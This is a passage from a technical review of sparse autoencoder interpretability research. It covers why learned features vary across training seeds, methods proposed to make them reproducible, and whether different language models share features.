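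Different seeds seem to produce unstable latents with different directions in much the same region. Gerasimov and colleagues found the subspace that best fitted one run's unstable latents, and it fitted those from other runs almost as well. They also trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions alone. It reached an F1 of about 0.7 and did nearly as well on runs it had not seen.

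To show that this could produce instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic dictionary in 32 dimensions. Of its 100 true features, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Each data point was a sum of eight features. TopK SAEs with different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but the features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 25%.

That is lower than random directions within the plane would produce. If every SAE had placed 20 latents there at random angles, nearly all of them would have had a partner within 46 degrees, close enough to pass the usual 0.7 threshold. The learned latents must have differed in more than their angle within the plane, perhaps because many of them included directions from outside it.

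It is also unclear whether the toy model's explanation applies to GPT-2. The toy model has 20 features in two dimensions, whereas GPT-2's unstable latents, roughly 1,600 per SAE, spread over an effective 450 to 500 dimensions. Directions don't have to be redundant in a space that large. The explanation could still work if the unstable latents form many small groups, each confined to a few dimensions of its own, but the effective rank of the whole set can't show whether they do.

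Gerasimov and colleagues present their results as evidence for one concrete mechanism and say the results do not prove that it produces every unstable feature in a real model. I find the recurring region more convincing than their specific account of how it leads to instability.

### Concepts that are not single directions

A concept may need several dimensions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined activations at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for concepts with a natural order, such as temperatures, ages, colours and days of the week. The activations formed smooth curves and surfaces on which similar values lay close together. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to that of the "Thursday" examples, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly, so the geometry seems to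 affect the model's behaviour.

An SAE can represent such a manifold with a small, fixed group of latents that spans the whole space containing it, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. It can also use different latents for different stretches of the manifold, as in the tiling of a circle. In both cases, many sets of directions can represent the manifold. For example, a set of latents spaced around a circle works equally well after a rotation, because a circle has no natural starting point. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that seeds disagree partly because each run settles on a different but equally valid set.

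On the Llama model, the number of latents needed to best reconstruct each manifold was well above the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, across five types of SAE. The SAEs mostly used many overlapping latents, which the paper calls dilution. Among the latents for calendar years, some fired on a particular final digit, and so every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. In synthetic data with known manifolds, SAEs captured the manifolds best when $k$ was close to the true number of active manifolds, and a larger $k$ led to dilution. This fits the finding that seeds agree less as $k$ rises.

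However, the main experiments compare types of SAE and levels of sparsity, not seeds, so they only suggest a link to instability. Simple circles are also unlikely to explain much of the instability. If three latents are spaced 120 degrees apart, rotating them by 60 degrees leaves each with a cosine of only 0.5 to the nearest old direction. But if six are evenly spaced, any rotation leaves each within 30 degrees of an old direction, and the resulting cosine of at least about 0.87 counts as a match. The explanation works only if each circle has very few latents or concepts occupy more than two dimensions.

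Its examples also differ from the latents that fail to reappear. On GPT-2, those latents were often about word fragments, which have no obvious order. Bhalla and colleagues call the word "manifold" partly a convention and partly a hope, and leave open whether real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

### What a one-pass encoder cannot do

Choosing the right latents is hard even with a perfect dictionary. The encoder of an ordinary SAE computes every latent's value in a single pass, without regard to which others are active. In the plane example, suppose that each latent's encoder vector equals its decoder direction and that the activation is exactly $d_2$. The three latents then have values 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The outer two are nonzero only because their directions overlap with $d_2$, but with $k = 2$ the SAE still keeps one of them. A procedure that subtracted $d_2$ before computing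 the other values would have a remainder of zero, so it would activate neither of the outer latents.

Better encoder weights cannot remove the problem. To recover every code with two or more active latents, each encoder vector would need a dot product of 1 with its own latent's decoder direction and 0 with all the others, so that $W_{enc} W_{dec} = I$. This requires at least as many dimensions as latents, but SAEs usually have far more latents. An encoder of this kind therefore cannot achieve the exact recovery that Song and colleagues' proof assumes, although it may come close for the codes that occur in practice.

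Nelson and colleagues compared the codes from different runs as well as the dictionaries. They matched the latents of two runs, then, for each input, divided the number of latents active in both runs by the number active in either. For ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, the dictionaries had a mean cosine similarity of 0.81, but the overlap between codes was only 0.40. With 40 latents active in each run, about 23 are shared, so two similar dictionaries can still encode the same token in noticeably different ways.

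They also prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes, by constructing a dictionary in which two different pairs of latents span the same plane. An encoder can then switch from one pair to the other without changing the reconstruction.

To find out how much of the inconsistency comes from the encoder, Nelson and colleagues tried two alternatives. One was orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower algorithm that adds latents one at a time and refits the code after each addition. The other was an encoder that makes five passes, so that each latent's value can depend on which others were active in the previous pass. These are the overlaps between codes from different runs, all for SAEs that allow negative values and that penalise overlap between directions likely to be used together:

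| How the code is computed | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass encoder | 0.487 | 0.526 |
| Matching pursuit on the same dictionaries | 0.913 | 0.472 |
| Five-pass encoder | 0.997 | 0.375 |

On synthetic data, the encoder was the obstacle, because the dictionaries were already good enough for matching pursuit to find consistent codes. On Pythia-160M, the five-pass encoder reduced the reconstruction error from 0.179 to 0.148 but made the codes less consistent. The same happened on DINOv2, a vision model. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the remaining difficulty is optimisation. Alternatively, real activations may have no exact sparse code, in which case a more flexible encoder has more ways to approximate them.

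Nelson and colleagues also prove a positive result that tolerates some reconstruction error. It requires that the latents active on any two inputs, taken together, roughly preserve the length of a code:

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|W_{dec}\,z\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

The three directions in the plane violate this condition badly, since the code (1, −1, 1) has length √3 but produces zero. If the condition holds and the data are varied enough, two SAEs with low error must have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, and the difference vanishes as the error goes to zero. After the paper was accepted, the researchers translated the proof into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and found that their assumption about varied data was too weak. They replaced the assumption and kept the result. The theorem is more realistic than one that requires perfect reconstruction, but it guarantees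 close agreement only when the error is small, which is not the case for SAEs trained on language models.

### Absorption, short training and rare features

Feature absorption also makes latents differ from the concepts people expect, but Paulo and Belrose argue that it is not the main cause of instability across seeds, because the two problems respond differently to the same changes. Raising $k$ reduces both absorption and agreement between seeds, while longer training increases both. Only a larger dictionary increases absorption while reducing agreement.

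This is good evidence against absorption as the main cause, though absorption could still make a smaller contribution. Paulo and Belrose also found no absorption in their own SAEs, but that adds little because the test was designed for the residual stream and their SAEs were trained on MLP outputs. Another reason to doubt absorption is that the incentive for it does not depend on the seed, so it could cause disagreement only where runs differ in which specific cases get their own latent.

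Too little training explains some low overlaps, but not the plateau in the share of unstable features on GPT-2. One would expect a plateau if several dictionaries fit equally well or if runs are stuck in different local optima, so the plateau isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

Rare features account for another part. Song and colleagues simulated ten groups of 80 features, with the second group half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. An SAE with 80 latents gave the common groups more than their share. The rule that the researchers fitted to the result,

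$$D_i \propto p_i^{1.4}$$

where $p_i$ is how often group $i$ occurs and $D_i$ is the number of latents it receives, implies about 38 latents for the most common group and one or two for the rarest. With so few latents for 80 features, the seed could easily decide which of them an SAE finds, or how it mixes them.

Rarity cannot be the only cause, since some latents that fire often also fail to reappear in other training runs. Rarity also differs from redundancy, because a rare feature may have a definite direction that a larger dictionary or more data would reveal, while no amount of data would determine the middle direction in the plane example.

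### Does instability mean that there are no true features?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations, not a complete list of the features that the model truly uses. Their evidence supports this claim about what an SAE returns, but it does not show that the model has no such list.

Disagreement between seeds can come entirely from the method, as shown by synthetic experiments in which the true features are built into the data. Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs usually failed to reproduce the 20 features in the plane, but the researchers partly recovered those features by clustering the examples on which exactly one unstable latent fired. Nelson and colleagues' one-pass encoders gave inconsistent codes for data that had a correct answer.

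Even if every seed learned the same features, those features could still be mixtures of the true ones. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every type of SAE makes assumptions about how a model encodes concepts, and that these assumptions determine which concepts it can detect. SAEs of the same type share these assumptions whatever their seed, so they may also share the resulting mistakes. Nelson and colleagues therefore treat agreement between runs as a prerequisite for finding the true features, not as proof of having found them.

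They also argue that if two SAEs propose different mechanisms for the same model, the two cannot both be correct. This follows if the true features are single directions. But if the model uses planes and curves, as Bhalla and colleagues propose, two dictionaries can accurately describe the same plane using different directions, because the choice of directions within the plane would not be a fact about the model.

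Intervening on the model could help distinguish these possibilities. If the unstable latents of different runs describe the same region, removing the whole region should change the model's outputs in the same way regardless of which run's latents define it, even if the effects of removing individual latents differ between runs.

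## Can training be changed so that the same features come back?

Several groups have changed how they train SAEs so that different seeds produce more similar dictionaries. Most report better agreement, but some of the gains come from how the researchers initialized the runs or measured the result. Features that agree across seeds can also still be wrong, because a method can make the same mistake every time.

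### Building directions from data points

An ordinary SAE can learn a decoder direction anywhere in activation space, even far from any activation the model produces. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) restricts this freedom by requiring every direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to one.

Learning a weight for every activation in a large dataset would be infeasible. Fel and colleagues therefore summarise the data first with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points and returns the centre, or centroid, of each group. If the rows of $C$ are the centroids, the rows of the dictionary are

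$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

Each row of $W$ holds the weights for one latent. $\Lambda$ is a correction that lets directions lie a short distance outside the set of possible averages of the centroids, and the researcher sets its maximum length, $\delta$. Training adjusts $W$ and $\Lambda$ but keeps $C$ fixed.

Fel and colleagues tested this on vision models, where image patches replace tokens. Ordinary TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 with different seeds had a mean cosine similarity of 0.54 when their features were matched one to one. Archetypal SAEs with the correction term reached 0.93, and they explained 89.3% of the variance, compared with 89.5% for TopK. On these figures, the constraint removes most of the instability and barely reduces explained variance.

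### A shared starting dictionary

The archetypal runs, however, all started from the same dictionary. In the published pseudocode, $W$ starts as the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ as zero, so each latent starts at the centroid with the same index, and the centroids are the same in every run. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that the distance between two archetypal dictionaries is therefore zero before training begins. The archetypal runs did differ in their initial encoder weights and in the order of the data, but the ordinary TopK runs also had different initial decoders.

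Brzozowski and Chung use "stability" for agreement between runs at the end of training and "stabilization" for convergence from different starting points. Only stabilization is evidence about the data. When two runs start far apart and finish close together, something in the activations must have moved them toward similar directions, whereas runs that start with the same dictionary can agree at the end simply because neither has moved far.

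To separate the two, Brzozowski and Chung tracked the distance between runs throughout training, measured as one minus the average best cosine. They used layer 6 of Pythia-160M, dictionaries of 4,096 latents and 50 million tokens. With the shared start, the distance stayed at zero throughout. They then kept the centroids but drew the weights and corrections at random for each seed, so the archetypal dictionaries started about 0.88 apart. These runs converged only to a distance of about 0.35, while ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts reached 0.17, so the constraint slowed convergence.

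A second experiment gave an ordinary TopK SAE the centroids as its starting dictionary. Distances here are one minus the mean cosine under one-to-one matching:

| | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia-160M: distance | Pythia-160M: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
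| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

On both models, runs agreed most closely when they shared a start and did not use the constraint. Adding the constraint reduced agreement and worsened reconstruction, and on Pythia explained variance fell by more than 15 percentage points.

This is strong evidence that the reported stability comes mostly from the shared starting point, but weaker evidence that the constraint never helps. The DINOv2 test used only images of rabbits, and its SAEs explained at best 57% of the variance, far below the 89% in the original experiments. The language test covered one layer of one small model, and Brzozowski and Chung did not vary the settings. They also propose a rival method, so they have a stake in the result.

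K-means starts from random points, so the centroids it gives an archetypal SAE can change with its seed, although they are arguably less arbitrary than a random seed because they are computed from the data. The random-start experiment did not test the effect of this variation, because it drew new weights but used the same centroids for every run. Rerunning k-means with a new seed for each SAE would test it directly.

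Starting from the same dictionary can still be useful because it lets two laboratories compare their results latent by latent, which is difficult otherwise. But any agreement between those results would not be independent confirmation.

### A common mean makes directions look alike

Cosine similarity can also overstate the agreement between archetypal dictionaries. Activations often have a large mean, so all the centroids lie in roughly the same direction from the origin. Suppose that each centroid is the sum of the mean $\mu$ and an individual part of length $s$, and that the individual parts are perpendicular to $\mu$ and to one another. Any two centroids then have a cosine of

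$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + s^2}$$

even though their individual parts have nothing in common. If the mean is twice as long as the individual parts, the cosine is 0.8, so every centroid would count as a match for every other under the usual threshold of 0.7.

The effect is smaller in practice but still substantial. Brzozowski and Chung found that the average cosine between different centroids was 0.362 on Pythia-160M and 0.298 on DINOv2. Subtracting the mean from the activations before running k-means reduced these to 0.002 and −0.001. The bias favours any method that keeps its directions near the centroids over one that starts from random directions.

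It is less clear how much this affected the published result. Fel and colleagues state that they standardised each coordinate of the activations, which would have removed the mean. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or code library, but the published figures may have come from different code. A baseline of 0.30 also could not produce a score of 0.93 on its own. The shared start is therefore the more serious objection, and it applies even if the activations were centred correctly.

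### Tying the encoder to the decoder

In most SAEs, a latent's encoder vector and decoder direction can diverge during training. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) measures how well the two match by their dot product, called the alignment score. In several types of SAE, many latents scored near one and many others near zero. Latents with higher scores tended to have closer matches in another SAE (a correlation of 0.65) and slightly better automatic explanations (0.32).

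The ideal value of one comes from a simple case. Suppose an SAE with a single latent, encoder vector $w$, decoder direction $d$ and no biases perfectly reconstructs an activation $x = \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ is positive. The latent's value is $w \cdot x = \alpha\,(w \cdot d)$, so the reconstruction is $\alpha\,(w \cdot d)\,d$. This equals $\alpha d$ only if $w \cdot d = 1$.

Aligned training forces every latent to meet this condition. Training adjusts a free vector $a_i$ for each latent and computes the encoder vector from it:

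$$w_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\|d_i\|^2}\, d_i$$

The second term adds just enough of the decoder direction to make $w_i \cdot d_i = 1$. This requires no new settings and almost no extra computation.

On Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, aligned SAEs reconstructed activations better than ordinary ones at the same sparsity and had almost no dead latents, whereas about 20% of latents were dead in ordinary L1 SAEs with 4,096 latents. On Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, aligned SAEs from different seeds also agreed more closely throughout training than ordinary ones did. The one clear drawback appeared in a test that removes latents for a misleading cue, such as gender when a classifier should predict profession. Ordinary SAEs did slightly better on this test on Gemma at the lowest L0 values.

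Brzozowski and Chung's explanation for the better agreement is less convincing. They argue that the constraint leaves training fewer ways to rotate the encoder and decoder independently. But the constraint fixes only one number per latent, so the encoder vector can still vary in every other dimension and the decoder direction is unconstrained.

Having almost no dead latents may explain much of the gain, since dead latents lower the average agreement. If a fifth of the latents are dead and match at 0.14 while the rest match at 0.80, the average is 0.67. Replacing the dead latents with typical working ones would raise it to 0.80, even if the original working latents became no more reproducible. Scores for working latents alone would show whether alignment also makes those latents more reproducible.

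### Solving for the code of each input

A one-pass encoder often chooses a poor code even when the dictionary is good, and the dictionary then learns from those poor codes. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, remove the encoder. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), finds the code for each activation $x$ by solving

$$\min_{f \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - W_{dec} f - b_{dec}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

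where $\|f\|_1$ is the sum of the latents' values. An iterative algorithm takes 30 steps towards the solution. Because the penalty shrinks the values, ConSDL then refits the active latents without it. With these codes fixed, it updates the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error, and a second penalty pushes apart latents that have similar directions and fire on the same input.

On Pythia-160M, sparse coding without refitting or the second penalty left 9,767 of 12,288 latents dead and explained 69% of the variance. Refitting removed the dead latents and raised explained variance to 92%.

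Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six other methods on two vision models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. They used three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels for each model, and their seeds changed both the starting weights and the order of the data. These are the averages:

| Method | Mean cosine between matched directions | Correlation between matched latents' values | Share of latents neither dead nor duplicated |
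|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| TopK | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| BatchTopK | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Matryoshka | 0.53 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Nelson and colleagues' SAE | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| ConSDL | 0.84 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

ConSDL's headline gains of 17.6% for directions and 35.9% for values are relative to the average of the six baselines, which the low Matryoshka scores pull down. Against the best baseline on each measure, the gains are 1.9% and 13.3%. ConSDL's main advantage is that it does well on both measures. The matching pursuit SAE has almost the same agreement in directions, but about a quarter of its latents are duplicates, and the values of its latents agree much less.

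The gains also vary by model. On Pythia-160M, the correlation between latents' values was 0.77 for ConSDL and 0.76 for L1 SAEs, and the best baseline's directions agreed slightly better than ConSDL's. The choice of settings may also have helped ConSDL a little. For ConSDL and the L1 SAEs, Choi and colleagues tried several penalties near each target sparsity and chose one partly by its agreement between seeds, whereas $k$ fixed the sparsity of the TopK SAEs. However, several other ConSDL settings also beat the baselines in a check on one vision model.

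How much reconstruction accuracy ConSDL loses depends on the model and settings. On CLIP, a vision model, its explained variance was between zero and five percentage points lower than that of a TopK SAE. Training took roughly eight to ten times as long per token as for a TopK SAE, and computing codes afterwards took about 20 times as long. Choi and colleagues have not tested the method on models with billions of parameters.

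ConSDL also doesn't remove the dependence on dictionary size. When Choi and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 3,000 and 12,000 latents, 45% to 55% of the reproducible latents in the smaller ConSDL dictionary matched at least two in the larger one. For L1 SAEs, the figure was 12% to 37%. On CLIP, one latent for golden retrievers matched six narrower ones, for features such as fur, tails and puppies. Two researchers using ConSDL would find more similar features if they chose the same dictionary size, but could still divide a concept more or less finely if they chose different sizes.

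### Using several runs at once

Researchers can also train several SAEs in the ordinary way and combine their features. Gerasimov and colleagues collected decoder directions from several TopK SAEs on GPT-2, removed near-duplicates, and estimated how often each direction reappeared. They initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 most reproducible directions and trained it briefly. It was close to an ordinary SAE in explained variance and performed about as well on SAEBench. A dictionary made from the least reproducible directions was much worse.

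A modest number of source runs was enough to fill most of the new dictionary with stable features. Most of the work is in training those runs and estimating how often their features reappear. But the brief training also moved some features towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that the unstable directions help with reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show that a single training run could be equally stable without reconstructing worse.

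Pooling favours features that most runs find, so the high stability that researchers then report is partly guaranteed. In a stricter test, two teams would build pooled dictionaries from separate sets of seeds and compare the results. Pooling may also discard features that an auditor needs if only a few runs find them.

Ensembling keeps more of them. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a method by Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, that can simply join the latents of several runs into one large dictionary. If a feature appears in each run independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs finds it is

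$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A feature that appears in 30% of runs has a 94% chance of appearing at least once in eight runs, but one that appears in 2% of runs has only a 15% chance. Joining runs therefore makes coverage more reproducible for moderately unstable features but helps much less with very unstable ones, and it also produces many duplicates.

Another approach is to give the latents an order. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) trains longer and longer initial parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation, and reports more consistent features. Matching ignores the order of the latents, so if matched features become more consistent, the training must have changed which features the SAE learns. Matryoshka SAEs use a similar idea with a few nested dictionary sizes, but in Choi and colleagues'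 comparison their directions agreed less, on average, than those of any other method. This kind of ordering therefore does not reliably make directions more reproducible.

### Can every run make the same mistake?

Features can be perfectly stable across training runs and still be useless as evidence about a model. An SAE that always kept its starting centroids would return the same dictionary every time, whether or not the language model used those directions. The most stable method in Fel and colleagues' comparison, an older technique called convex non-negative matrix factorisation, had a mean cosine of 0.933 but explained only 55% of the variance.

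Duplicate latents can also raise agreement. When Choi and colleagues trained ConSDL without the penalty on similar latents, its mean cosine on CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but thousands of its latents were near-copies of others. After they removed the copies, using a strict rule that discarded 41% of the dictionary, the score fell back to 0.78.

The best evidence that agreement between seeds indicates a correct dictionary comes from Choi and colleagues' synthetic data. Across seven methods and 16 settings, this agreement correlated at 0.90 with how well the dictionary matched the true directions. For the latents' values, the correlation was 0.99. ConSDL recovered the true dictionary almost perfectly in every setting, even with 12,288 equally common features, where TopK SAEs had a mean cosine of only 0.18 with it.

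Even there, two SAEs could agree with each other without matching the true features. In the setting with the largest dictionary and the most uneven feature frequencies, two matching pursuit SAEs had a mean cosine similarity of 0.60 with each other but only 0.19 with the true directions, and they explained none of the variance.

The synthetic data also left out an important cause of shared mistakes. Each feature occurred independently of the others, so no feature implied another and the loss did not reward absorption. In a language model, the loss favours an S latent that does not fire on "short", whatever the seed. If "short" is common enough to get its own latent in every run, every run could learn an S latent with the same exception. Comparing the runs would then show a stable S latent without revealing that it misses "short". This argument is based on the loss, and measuring absorption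 in matched latents across seeds would test it.

Aligned training would not necessarily prevent absorption, because the fully absorbed solution in the earlier example satisfies the alignment constraint. The S latent had encoder vector $f_1 - f_2$ and decoder direction $f_1$, where $f_1$ stands for "starts with S" and $f_2$ for whatever is specific to "short". The "short" latent had encoder vector $\sqrt{2} f_2$ and decoder direction $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$. For each latent, the dot product of the encoder vector and decoder direction is exactly one. Pooling could even favour such latents, because it selects whatever reappears most often.

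Choosing a method only for its agreement across seeds could also mean rejecting a better one. Matryoshka SAEs removed about nine tenths of the measured absorption on Gemma 2 2B, but their directions agreed less across seeds, on average, than those of the other six methods Choi and colleagues tested. The two results come from different models, but they give no reason to expect the most reproducible dictionary to have the fewest missed cases.

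Testing whether features are correct requires comparing them with something other than another SAE. Fel and colleagues ran two such tests, which the critique of their stability result does not address. The first used image classifiers whose final layer has a known direction for each class, and measured the cosine similarity between each class direction and the nearest decoder direction. With the largest dictionaries on one classifier, the average was 0.29 for TopK and 0.50 for archetypal SAEs. The second used collages of four objects and tested whether a single latent could detect each object. On DINOv2, accuracy was 81% for TopK and 94% for archetypal SAEs. These results suggest that building directions from data has some value even if it doesn't make independent runs converge. Repeating both tests with a TopK SAE initialized from the same centroids would show whether the higher scores come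 from the constraint or the initialization.

For language models, a fair test of a new method would start each run from a different dictionary, centre the activations, and report working latents separately from dead and duplicated ones. Researchers could then check the latents that reappear against labelled text, including cases where a latent should fire but doesn't. They could also remove each latent's contribution and see whether the model's predictions change on the labelled cases and stay the same elsewhere. Synthetic data in which some features imply others would be a useful addition. Because the true features are known, researchers could check whether a method that gives more consistent features across runs also prevents the runs from sharing the same errors.

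## Do different models learn the same features?

Changing the seed or the dictionary size changes which features a researcher finds in a single language model. Different models might also have different features. The claim that separately trained models learn the same features is called universality. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Olah and colleagues (2020), who found similarities between the early layers of different image models. If universality holds, much of what researchers learn about one model will apply to others.

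Universality can mean several things. Individual features may recur, so that a feature for Arabic script in one model has a counterpart in another that responds to the same text. Researchers test this by matching features one at a time. Relations between features may also recur, even if the features don't match one to one. For example, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) note in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* that features for the months form a circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Researchers test this by comparing groups of features or the subspaces they span. Finally, whole activation spaces may have a similar geometry, so that texts close together in one model are close together in another. Researchers can test this without finding any features.

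The early tests compared neurons. Li and colleagues (2016) correlated neurons across image networks trained from different seeds and found that some had close matches while others had none. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) found that only a small share of neurons recurred across GPT-2 models with different seeds. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic, and found that the networks all used one family of algorithms, but different runs learned different members of it. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, so two models could share many features and still have few matching neurons.

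### Why directions cannot be compared across models

Decoder cosines are meaningless between separately trained models, even if the models always give the same outputs. Suppose a model's residual stream carries the activation $x$, and $R$ is a random rotation. We can build a copy of the model in which every layer undoes the rotation before it reads the stream and applies it again when it writes. The copy carries $Rx$ instead of $x$ but gives the same output for every text. A feature with direction $d$ in the original has direction $Rd$ in the copy, and in 768 dimensions the cosine between $d$ and $Rd$ is nearly always within 0.1 of zero. If the two models have different widths, such as Pythia-70M with 512 dimensions and Pythia-160M with 768, the cosine is undefined.

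Rotating the activation space doesn't change which tokens a feature is active on, so correlating the latents' values on the same text still works. The alternative is to learn a map from one model's activation space to the other's and compare directions after applying it.

Both methods have drawbacks. Correlating values token by token works only if the two models divide text in the same way, so Lan and colleagues compared only models with the same tokeniser. A learned map can create some of the agreement it is used to measure.

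### A Transformer and a Mamba model

Wang and colleagues compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, two models trained on the same text collection. Pythia is a Transformer, in which each token can draw directly on earlier tokens, while Mamba carries a running summary of the text from token to token. They trained an L1 SAE with 24,576 latents at every layer of each model and recorded the latents' values on a million tokens. For each Pythia latent, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the latent with the highest correlation.

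They repeated the search on a Pythia model trained from another seed, and on a second set of SAEs for the original Pythia:

| Latents compared with those of the original Pythia SAEs | Mean best correlation |
|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.806 |
| SAEs on a Pythia with another seed | 0.725 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random SAEs | Below 0.2 |

The correlation between Pythia and Mamba is 0.319 short of perfect. Two sets of SAEs on the same model already fall short by 0.194, about three fifths of that gap. Retraining Pythia adds 0.081, and changing the architecture adds 0.044. These effects may not simply add up, but they suggest that most of the apparent disagreement between Pythia and Mamba comes from the SAEs.

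More than a quarter of Pythia's latents had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. The best match tended to be at a similar relative depth, such as about halfway through both models. Neurons matched far less well, with a mean correlation of 0.291.

The averages need to be read with care because several Pythia latents could be matched to the same Mamba latent. Mamba also has twice as many layers as Pythia, which gives each latent more candidates and may raise its score slightly. When Wang and colleagues inspected pairs by hand, a higher correlation did not always mean a closer match in meaning, because correlation also depended on how complex the feature was. They therefore compared each Pythia latent's best correlation in Mamba with its best correlation in the retrained Pythia. The two differed by less than 0.05 for more than 60% of latents.

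Similar features can come from different mechanisms. Mamba and Transformer models both have a circuit for continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. But Mamba often stores information about a token at the position after it, and Wang and colleagues found no such tendency in Transformers.

### Relations between features

Lan and colleagues asked whether features that match across models also have similar relations to one another. They paired latents by activation correlation and discarded pairs that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding. They kept only pairs whose latents shared a keyword among their five strongest tokens, and removed cases where several latents had the same partner. They then compared the decoder directions of the remaining pairs with two measures that ignore rotation.

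Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the distances between features in one dictionary with the distances between their partners in the other. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) finds the weighted sums of coordinates in each space that correlate most strongly across the pairs. Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. The RSA score was only 0.195, though random pairings scored close to zero.

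SVCCA can stay high when one space is a stretched version of the other, but stretching changes distances and lowers RSA. Given the gap between the two scores, the matched features seem to have a similar linear arrangement in both models but different distances between them.

Some groups of related features matched especially well. For 24 pairs of emotion features in Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, SVCCA was 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. Results varied by topic and model. Country features matched well between the two Pythia models, but their score between Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 was not reliably better than chance.

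These scores describe a minority of features, since usually only about 20% of the pairs passed the filters, which favour latents that already look alike. The share that passed also depends heavily on the SAEs. It was 20% to 30% with public SAEs, some of them trained on about 8 billion tokens, but only 2% to 4% with the group's own SAEs, trained on 100 million tokens. A small overlap may therefore reflect short SAE training rather than a difference between the models.

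Lan and colleagues also compared SAEs on Pythia-70M with SAEs on a version with random weights. Similarity was very low on both measures, which is some evidence that the other scores reflect what the models learned and not only patterns in the text. But these SAEs were trained only briefly and only 1% of pairs survived, so the control is weaker evidence than the low scores suggest.

### Moving features with a linear map

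Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned maps between models of different sizes in the same family. For a smaller model A and a larger model B, each map has the form

$$x_B \approx P_{\uparrow}\, x_A + b_{\uparrow}, \qquad x_A \approx P_{\downarrow}\, x_B + b_{\downarrow}$$

Training minimises the error of both maps between the two models' activations and encourages each map to undo the other. A map was tested by running text through the early layers of one model, converting the activation, and passing the result through the later layers of the other model to produce a prediction.

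This worked well for GPT-2. Starting in GPT-2 Small and finishing in GPT-2 Medium gave a next-token loss of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for Small alone and 2.77 for Medium alone. The later layers of Medium could therefore use Small's activations, but the combination did not improve on Small alone. It worked less well for Gemma 2, where going from the 2B model to the 9B model gave a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the 2B model alone and 2.36 for the 9B model alone.

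The maps can also move a whole SAE. A decoder direction $d_i$ in model A becomes $P_{\uparrow} d_i$ in model B, and an encoder vector $w_i$ becomes $P_{\downarrow}^{\top} w_i$. The moved SAEs reconstructed activations better than random ones but much worse than SAEs trained on the larger model. One reason is that an SAE from Pythia-70M can cover at most 512 of the 768 dimensions in Pythia-160M. However, training that started from a moved SAE needed 30% to 50% less computation to reach a high explained variance.

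The latents also moved less during this training than randomly initialized ones did. This suggests that the map had given them useful starting positions, but not that a randomly initialized SAE would have found the same directions. Runs that share a starting point can stay near it even if runs with different starting points would not converge.

Chen and colleagues also moved steering vectors from Gemma 2 2B to 9B. Steering vectors are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and these were meant to make the model respond in a chosen language. After the move, some worked about as well as vectors computed on the larger model, and others hardly worked.

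This is good evidence that models of one family, trained on the same data, represent much of the same information in linearly related ways. It is weaker evidence that they share individual features, because a linear map transfers an incorrect dictionary just as well as a correct one. If a latent in the smaller model mixes two features, the corresponding direction in the larger model will mix them too.

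### One dictionary for several models

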